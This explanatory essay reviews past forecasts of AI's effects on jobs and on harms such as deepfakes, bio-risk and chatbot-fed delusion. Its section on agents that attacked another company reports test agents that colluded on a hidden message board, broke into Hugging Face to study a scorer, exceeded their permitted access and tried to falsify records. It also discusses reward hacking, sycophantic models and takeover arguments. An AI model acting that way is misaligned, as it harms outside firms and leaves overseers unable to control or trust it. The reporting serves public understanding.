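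They still thought people would keep work that depends on in-person trust, radically new ideas, or moving through unpredictable places. They also defended their focus on whole occupations rather than separate tasks. Electric street lights replaced lamplighters without automating tasks such as climbing lampposts, so an assessment of which tasks a machine could do would have wrongly rated the job as safe.

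Some of the new predictions have proved wrong. Frey and Osborne suspected that language models were already near their upper limit, and didn't expect larger versions of the same models to widen the scope of automation much. The best models' time horizons on METR's tests have since grown from minutes to hours. Larger models alone didn't produce that gain, but automation still widened much faster than Frey and Osborne expected.

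They also thought AI would mainly help beginners. In early experiments, the least experienced programmers, writers and customer service agents gained the most from it. They compared this to satellite navigation, which let drivers who didn't know a city compete with its taxi drivers. When Uber arrived in a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%, but the number of jobs didn't. On this view, experienced workers in exposed jobs had more reason to worry than newcomers.

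### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, who correctly forecast cheap computing power, also observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Walking across a room feels easy because we don't notice the difficult part.

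If Moravec's paradox is right, office work should be easier to automate than most manual work. Frey and Osborne accepted part of the paradox in 2013, when they listed perception and manipulation as one of three bottlenecks to automation. But the other two bottlenecks protected educated workers, and they concluded that low-wage jobs would be automated first. Driving, radiology and programming test both views.

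**Driving.** Many people expected driving to be among the first jobs to be automated. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Frey and Osborne thought that detailed maps had greatly simplified navigation, and that better sensors would make computers potentially safer drivers than people.

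Neither company met its date, but robotaxis now work. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. At two rides an hour and 40 hours a week each, it would take about 5,000 human drivers to provide that many. Driverless trucks are further behind. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. American employers had about 2 million heavy truck drivers in 2024, up from about 1.5 million in 2010.

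Forecasters therefore expected self-driving cars at least five years too early. Moravec's paradox explains part of the delay. Frey and Osborne add that people can correct a bad paragraph but can't undo a fatal crash. A car that handles 99.9% of situations well is impressive in a demonstration but still too dangerous to use on a motorway.

**Radiology.** In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years end in late 2026.

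American hospitals still don't have enough radiologists. Radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists that year than in 2016. The clinic uses AI widely, and American regulators have approved hundreds of AI tools for medical images. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

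This defence works for his prediction about what AI could do, but not for his advice. A student who followed it in 2016 would have missed one of the best-paid specialties in medicine. Frey and Osborne did better with their estimate of 0.4% for physicians. Radiology also fits Moravec's paradox poorly, since reading a scan is a perceptual task and AI learned to do much of it early. But a scan is a still picture in a standard format, and hospitals have millions of old ones with a diagnosis attached. Perception seems to be hardest for machines when they also have to act in a changing scene.

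**Programming.** Frey and Osborne wrote in their 2013 study that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable". But their model gave application developers only a 4.2% probability of computerisation, because the job scored highly for originality. The written prediction proved more accurate than the model's, as programmers were among the first professionals to hand large parts of their work to AI. This fits Moravec's paradox, and it also helped that code is plentiful online and easy to test by running it.

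The model did get one distinction right. It put computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code, at 48%, far above the developers who design the software. The *Washington Post* calculated in March 2025 that the number of Americans working as programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of developers had barely changed. Some of that fall may reflect changes in job titles, and technology companies were also cutting staff for other reasons.

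### Why faster tasks don't make a job equally faster

Suppose that AI does 30% of a job ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that took 100 hours now takes 70 hours for the unchanged part and 3 hours for the rest. The general formula, where p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster it gets, is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI made 30 hours of a 100-hour job ten times as fast, the whole job would take 73 hours, making the worker 1.37 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the worker would be only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70 hours would remain. To double the worker's speed with a tenfold gain, AI would have to cover about 56% of the job.

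Radiologists at three hospitals spent about 36% of their time interpreting images, according to one time study. If AI made that part ten times as fast, they would work 1.48 times as fast overall. A hospital that then did 50% more scans would need about as many radiologists as before.

Software gives us a chance to compare this arithmetic with data. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

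| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but developers released only 30% more software. If we assume that producing 17.3 times as much code means writing code 17.3 times faster, the formula gives a 1.3-fold overall speed-up when writing code is about 24% of the work. This comparison is rough because longer code isn't necessarily better.

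Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. Suppose that code C and review R matter equally, and that both start at 1:

output = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

If developers double the code without doing more review, output rises by 21%. If they produce unlimited code, it rises by only 26%.

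The study is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. The matching reduces this problem, and the researchers found no similar jump when they applied their method to coding tools without AI. But a randomised trial in 2025 found that experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI. Although those developers used earlier agents, the result is a reason to want more experiments.

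Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or hard to find. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment is about people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to follow firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

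Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. By June 2026, employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

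Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The change is large for the people affected but small for the economy. The exposed jobs employed 57% of these young people, who made up less than a tenth of the sample. If exposed jobs had kept pace, total employment in the sample would have been about 1% higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

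The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. A second calculation compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms in the data since 2018, and adjusts for other differences between occupations. The ranges come from the study's standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
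| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates, which economists at Google had blamed for the gap, according to Fortune (2026), makes almost no difference. Adjusting for education changes the gap much more. Education may partly explain the gap without AI, if firms have cut back on graduates for some other reason. But AI may also affect graduates' jobs most because it is good at the written knowledge that universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect we want to measure.

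### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think that many researchers have mistaken remote work's effect on hiring for AI's. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so they have a reason to hire experienced people instead. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

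The study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When the researchers included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be distinguished from zero.

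The timing helps their case, because the junior share of hiring was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared, according to the newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. In a separate study of new workers, the economist Joshua Mask found that those in jobs suited to remote work earned less, but exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

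The payroll study, however, still finds most of its gap after adjusting for remote work with Lambert and Schindler's measure. Lambert and Schindler track the junior share of new hires, including the decline before ChatGPT, which AI can't have caused. The payroll study counts young people in work, starting in November 2022. Remote work could therefore explain much of the decline in the junior share of hires and less of the decline in young people's employment.

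Two further findings from Brynjolfsson and colleagues support AI as the explanation. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them. Jobs where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work didn't show the same pattern, and remote work doesn't obviously explain that difference. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but 19% is too high an estimate of its effect to rely on, and the true figure could be less than half that.

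Unemployment figures show a milder problem. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the rate for recent graduates rose from about 4% in late 2022 to 5.7% in late 2025, compared with around 7% after the 2008 financial crisis. But this measure can miss the kind of change that appears in the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a developer and now works in a shop doesn't count as unemployed.

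### How many firms use AI

AI can't yet have changed most jobs if few firms use it. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses. At that pace, half of firms would use AI about four and a half years later, although adoption rarely grows at a steady rate.

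Surveys of workers find higher rates of AI use than surveys of firms do, approaching 50% in the studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. The results can differ because most firms are small, so a few large employers can account for many workers, and because some people use a chatbot without their employer's involvement. Neither kind of survey shows how much of the work has changed. A firm that uses AI only to draft emails resembles the early factories that replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the same shafts to drive the machines.

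Findings also depend on study design. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' answers about their use of AI to official employment records, and found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their study measured actual use rather than exposure, but it covers a different labour market and an earlier period than the American payroll data.

### Which predictions about the order held

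The forecast that low-wage manual jobs would go first has failed so far. Frey and Osborne's model gave construction labourers an 88% probability of automation and management analysts 13%. In the newer AI exposure rankings that Lambert and Schindler use, management consultants are near the top and construction labourers near the bottom. Frey and Osborne were right that machine learning would spread far beyond routine work, but so far they have been wrong about whom it would affect. Moravec's paradox, from 25 years earlier, was a better guide because it held that reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement.

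People later expected AI to help beginners at the expense of experts. That was right about productivity in the first experiments, but it also looks wrong for hiring. If AI lets a beginner do better work, a firm might hire more beginners, or it might give the same tool to an experienced employee and hire nobody. The payroll data fit the second response better, at least in jobs where AI does the task itself.

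Other predictions have held. Frey and Osborne expected plumbers, nurses and physicians to be safe from automation, and so far they are. They were also right to distinguish programmers from developers. Chatbots have spread faster than driverless trucks, which fits Frey and Osborne's 2023 view that AI would spread first where mistakes do little harm.

It is too early to judge forecasts of mass job loss among office workers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. In January 2026 he repeated the warning about entry-level jobs. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

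The researchers whose data people most often cite for such forecasts have become more careful. In their August 2026 revision, summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, they reported a wider gap but said that better data had made some of their estimates less stable. Those estimates compare workers within the same firms and had supplied the headline figure in earlier versions. The researchers decline to predict whether the gap will keep growing, stop growing or reverse. Suleyman's forecast has a deadline of August 2027, so it will be the first of these forecasts that can be clearly judged right or wrong.

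## Harms and side effects: what was expected and what occurred

Warnings about other harms rarely include a number or a deadline, as job forecasts often do, so after almost any accident somebody can find an old warning that seems to fit. A harm should therefore count as expected only if a prominent, dated document named it before it occurred. A general statement that criminals will misuse AI isn't enough.

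*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) is the best baseline. It describes how people might use AI to attack others, and considers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic.

### The list of 2018

The report has 19 scenarios in three groups:

- **Digital (8):** personalised fraud, including chatbots that win a victim's trust; automatic discovery of software flaws; automated hacking; crowds of fake visitors that overwhelm a website; automated dialogue with ransom victims; choosing the victims most likely to pay; tampering with the data a model learns from; and copying a company's model by questioning it.
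- **Physical (5):** terrorist use of commercial drones or driverless cars; weapons that give unskilled people the abilities of skilled attackers; one person launching many drones; cooperating swarms; and attacks from far away or long after the attacker has left.
- **Political (6):** automated surveillance of dissenters; fake video and audio of leaders; personalised disinformation; finding influential people to bribe or mislead; flooding the news with noise; and steering what users of a platform see.

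Much of the list follows from one argument about labour. Suppose a fraudster needs an hour to research and write a personal email that fools 1 person in 20, while a generic email fools 1 in 100,000. In 100 hours the fraudster can fool 5 people with personal emails, or 10 by sending a million generic ones. If software does this work, the fraudster can send a million personal emails and fool 50,000 people.

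Several of the digital scenarios have come true. Brundage and colleagues thought a chatbot might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the apparent colleagues were deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI). In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work.

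The report's physical scenarios have come true mostly in war. Russia and Ukraine both use huge numbers of cheap drones, some with software that steers them over the last stretch to the target. But there is no well-known case of terrorists using an autonomous swarm, or of anyone assassinating a minister with a cleaning robot, as happens in one of the report's hypothetical scenarios.

Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out accidents, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and races between companies or armies. They also wrote that they had not foreseen every malicious use people would invent. A harm missing from their list may therefore have been outside its scope. If so, the fair test is whether it appeared in another prominent document.

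### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and said AI was amplifying them. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the street magician who made the recording needed 20 minutes and $1. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the consultant who hired him, and nobody made another such call on that scale before the November election.

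*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government retribution.

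For the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar material without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each. They argue that the hard part is still getting people to see and believe a lie, since making one was already cheap. In one American count of false election claims, "cheap fakes" made with ordinary editing, such as slowed-down speeches, outnumbered AI-generated items seven to one.

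The database includes only what reporters noticed, and a successful deepfake or a paragraph written by a chatbot is easy to miss. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI wouldn't cause a misinformation disaster, so they were evaluating their own forecast. But other evidence supports their conclusion about the largest falsehoods. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI didn't drive the two major false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Other researchers in the same article, though, saw deepfakes stirring up hostility between parties.

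*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason why deception was less common than fact-checkers expected. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because a hidden fake could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. If that is the main restraint, deception could still grow among people the courts can't reach.

Besides fake recordings, the 2018 report expected attempts to influence voters with messages tailored to each person. Two large studies published in December 2025 tested conversations with chatbots. Researchers reported in *Nature* that before the 2024 US election, talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than campaign advertisements usually achieve. In *Science*, another team reported on nearly 77,000 people in Britain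 who discussed politics with 19 models. Tailoring the arguments to each person increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and their claims were more often false.

Brundage and colleagues were therefore right that AI could persuade people, but their emphasis on personal tailoring looks like a direction error. The participants in these studies had also agreed to talk to a chatbot, which a campaign can't make voters do.

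The report mentioned sexual deepfakes, which had appeared on Reddit in late 2017, but treated them mainly as a sign that people would soon be unable to trust video. A 2019 count by the company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography. In January 2026, regulators in several countries investigated xAI after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real women on request. This harm was already occurring in 2018, so it can't count as a successful forecast, but people could have seen what most deepfakes would be used for by looking at the ones already being made.

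### Novices in a biology laboratory

None of the 19 scenarios involves biology, but by 2023 researchers and AI companies were publicly warning that chatbots might help untrained people make biological weapons. No attack of this kind is known to have happened, so the best evidence comes from an experiment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

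Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% versus 55%) and got further on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Experts and superforecasters had expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. In the tournaments, similar groups had underestimated AI's test scores. These errors are compatible, because a model can answer a virologist's exam question and still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

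Too few people finished for the result to show that AI makes no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group would have finished instead of 6.6%, and a trial of this size would have detected that effect only about 36% of the time.

The trial is even less informative about newer models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since later models, better tools and more practised users could all change the result. The trial also didn't test what AI can do for trained biologists, or whether a novice could obtain materials and set up a laboratory.

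### Attachment and delusion

Brundage and colleagues foresaw that people would come to trust chatbots after long conversations, but they considered only how criminals could use that trust to defraud them. Some of the most widely reported harm has since involved no criminal. People have become dependent on chatbots, and some have come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they had made a great discovery or uncovered a plot. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have sued Character.AI and OpenAI.

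The way companies train chatbots partly explains this. If users rate agreeable answers highly and the company trains the model on those ratings, the model becomes more agreeable. It then tends to build on a strange idea that a friend might question. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update flattered users too much. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

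In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300, or 0.33%, has schizophrenia, so a service this large would have many psychotic users even if it had no effect on them.

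A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025 came closer to measuring effects. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT every day, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. In January 2026, researchers who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They did not follow the users afterwards. Serious cases therefore probably make up a small share of use but affect many people, and nobody knows how many of those people would have been well without a chatbot.

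The 2018 report missed this harm, but Joseph Weizenbaum had described it more than forty years earlier. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled his surprise that even brief use could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In August 2023, after the first isolated cases but well before the many reports of 2025, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

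### Agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measured hacking ability. Each agent had to work out how to get a secret code on its own, isolated from the other agents and the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had instead set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

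In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got the codes, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a primary reason for the attack, though it also describes the agents' efforts to pass the check they expected. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

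Researchers had long expected AI systems to cheat in this general way. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by circling without ever finishing the race. The same year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed such behaviour as "reward hacking" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* listed collusion between AI systems among the main dangers.

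The details were much less expected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators and the forecaster who came third in AI Digest's survey, lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating. She had assumed that a few agents had got out separately, that people who mentioned "notes" between them had probably misunderstood, and that the agents wanted the answers. She also hadn't expected agents to sacrifice their own chances on a task to help the group, or to try to falsify the records of what they had done. The lists included the general danger, but it was surprising that it appeared during a company's own safety test and that the agents broke into another company because they were curious about a scorer.

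Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover, and wrote at the end of August that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. One reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task. The records support parts of both views. The agents cooperated on a large scale, but they obstructed each other's work and made little effort to hide from people.

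OpenAI had internal warnings too. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. A correct general forecast therefore helped little until someone recognised the early signs as what it had predicted.

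### Memory chips and electricity

AI has also affected people who don't use it, because it uses chips and power that they need too. The chips that train and run large models need a fast kind of memory. Making one gigabyte of it takes about as much factory capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary memory, and three companies make most of the world's supply of both. As they switched production to the faster kind, ordinary memory became scarce. In December 2025 one of the three, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers, and in early 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to nearly double in one quarter. Brundage and colleagues excluded indirect effects of this kind.

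Forecasts of electricity use have a longer and worse record. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills projected in *Forbes* that computers and the internet would use half of America's electricity within a decade. In 2010, data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues drew wide attention to the energy needed to train language models. The International Energy Agency later estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030.

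Data centres cluster together, so their share of electricity use can be large locally even when it is small globally. In PJM, the power market that covers much of the eastern United States, the price of reserving generating capacity rose about ninefold for 2025–26, and the market's independent monitor attributed most of the total cost to data centres. Residents have organised against new sites over bills, noise and water. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in roughly the next three months, though opposition may not have been the only cause. Strubell's warning was about energy and carbon, and did not forecast this local opposition.

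### What the lists caught

| Harm | Who named it first | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected and occurred** | | |
| Fraud by fake video call | Brundage and colleagues | Arup, 2024 |
| Hacking done mostly by AI | Brundage and colleagues | Reported in 2025 |
| AI systems cheating beyond their permission | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
| Delusion encouraged by a chatbot | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Many reports; frequency unknown |
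| **Expected and not seen so far** | | |
| AI fakes dominating election misinformation | Brundage and colleagues, in part | Not in 2024 |
| Terrorist drone swarms | Brundage and colleagues | No well-known case |
| Biological attack by novices using AI | Researchers and companies, by 2023 | No known case |
| **Occurred without being on these lists** | | |
| Agents breaking into a company to study a test's scorer | Nobody prominent | 2026 |
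| Shortage of ordinary memory chips | Nobody prominent | 2025–26 |
| Local campaigns that stop data centres | Nobody prominent | From 2024 |

The label "nobody prominent" is provisional, since an earlier warning may turn up. The classification also depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Describing the Hugging Face attack as "AI agents hack a company" would put it entirely in the first group.

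Case reports are an uneven record of what has gone wrong. A lawsuit or a breach at a famous company gets weeks of coverage, while a small firm that loses money to a cloned voice may tell nobody. If the share of incidents that people report doubles, the count doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same. The company involved also often controls the evidence. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. METR has since called for investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder.

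A harm may also fail to appear because people acted on the warning. The $6 million fine may have discouraged other fake calls from presidents, and AI companies now block many dangerous questions about biology. Cases where the precaution was absent can help separate a prevented harm from a mistaken forecast. After Meta released its LLaMA model openly in 2023, the company had little control over its use, yet Kapoor and Narayanan found no sign of the large-scale voter persuasion some people had feared. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety filters for their trial, so those filters can't explain why so few novices succeeded.

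## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

People have drawn opposite lessons from past forecasts. Some think they show that AI scenarios are too detailed to believe, while others think the details hardly matter because the outcome is clear. People also disagree about whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did, and some think the two are so different that the comparison is misleading.

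### Detailed scenarios

A forecast in the form of a story can't be more likely than the least likely event in it, and it is usually much less likely. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of going as described, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Detail makes a story feel more likely, even to professionals. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters at a conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although its scenario included an extra event.

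By contrast, an outcome becomes more likely when several routes lead to it. If there are five independent routes to human-level AI, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Human-level AI can therefore be likely even if each route to it will probably fail.

Real steps and routes are rarely independent, because they share causes. Imagine an even chance that AI research goes well over the next decade. If it does, each step in the scenario has a 95% chance and each route 35%. If it doesn't, the figures are 65% and 5%. The averages are still 80% and 20%, but the results change:

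| | Independent | One shared cause | Completely linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps happen | 11% | 31% | 80% |
| At least one of five routes succeeds | 67% | 56% | 20% |

Shared causes make a long scenario more likely than multiplying the probabilities of its steps would suggest. They also weaken the argument that at least one of many routes is bound to work.

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of successive stages can go badly wrong if they don't adjust each one for success at the earlier stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

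Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors compared their scenario "AI 2027" to military war games about Taiwan, which are useful even if a real war wouldn't follow the script. They never claimed that everything in the scenario would happen. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts in the same way. Defence planners prepare for events that are plausible, serious and hard to deal with, without waiting for everyone to agree on the probabilities.

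This is a good reason to write scenarios, but not to quote one as a forecast. Readers can also act on one step without believing the rest. In "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model. A security team at a real company can judge how likely such a theft is without deciding whether AI will take over AI research in 2027.

### Knowing the end but not the path

Someone who rejects every detailed scenario may still think the outcome is clear. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds this view in a 1983 article by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. Vinge expected machines to become more intelligent than people and to change history beyond recognition, an event he called the *singularity*. He was less confident about how this would happen, which he said could not yet be predicted but was "not important".

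Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take a similar view in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. They don't claim to know how it would do so. Similarly, a chess player facing a much stronger program can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. The book describes one way AI could wipe out humanity, but only as an illustration.

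The forecast that a chess program will beat a human is safe because such programs have beaten people in a huge number of games. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show by argument that a superintelligence's aims would conflict with ours and that nobody could stop it. A reader who doubts either claim has reason to doubt the outcome they predict.

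People also expected flying cars without agreeing on how to build them. Engineers tried many designs, but these shared the same few obstacles, such as cost and the need for either a runway or a lot of power. Having many designs therefore made success less likely than it would have been if each were an independent route. Anyone who expects AI to reach human level by one route or another should ask what all the routes need. Better algorithms and brain emulation, for example, both need a lot of computing power.

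Video calls are a better precedent for Vinge's forecast. George du Maurier drew one in 1878, and AT&T's Picturephone failed in the 1970s. Video calling arrived anyway, through laptops and smartphones that AT&T hadn't planned for. Unlike Vinge, however, du Maurier set no deadline, so his idea could still come true more than a century later.

Dated forecasts of the singularity have done less well so far. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, but it did not. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

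Physics helps explain why video calls arrived and the family helicopter didn't. Sending pictures kept getting cheaper as chips improved, but no improvement in design removes the energy needed to hold a tonne of metal in the air. AI looks more like the video call in this respect. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't need much energy in principle. But we can't tell from the brain what a machine of equal ability would cost or whether people could trust it, just as people could see from birds that flight was possible but not whether a family could afford to fly to work.

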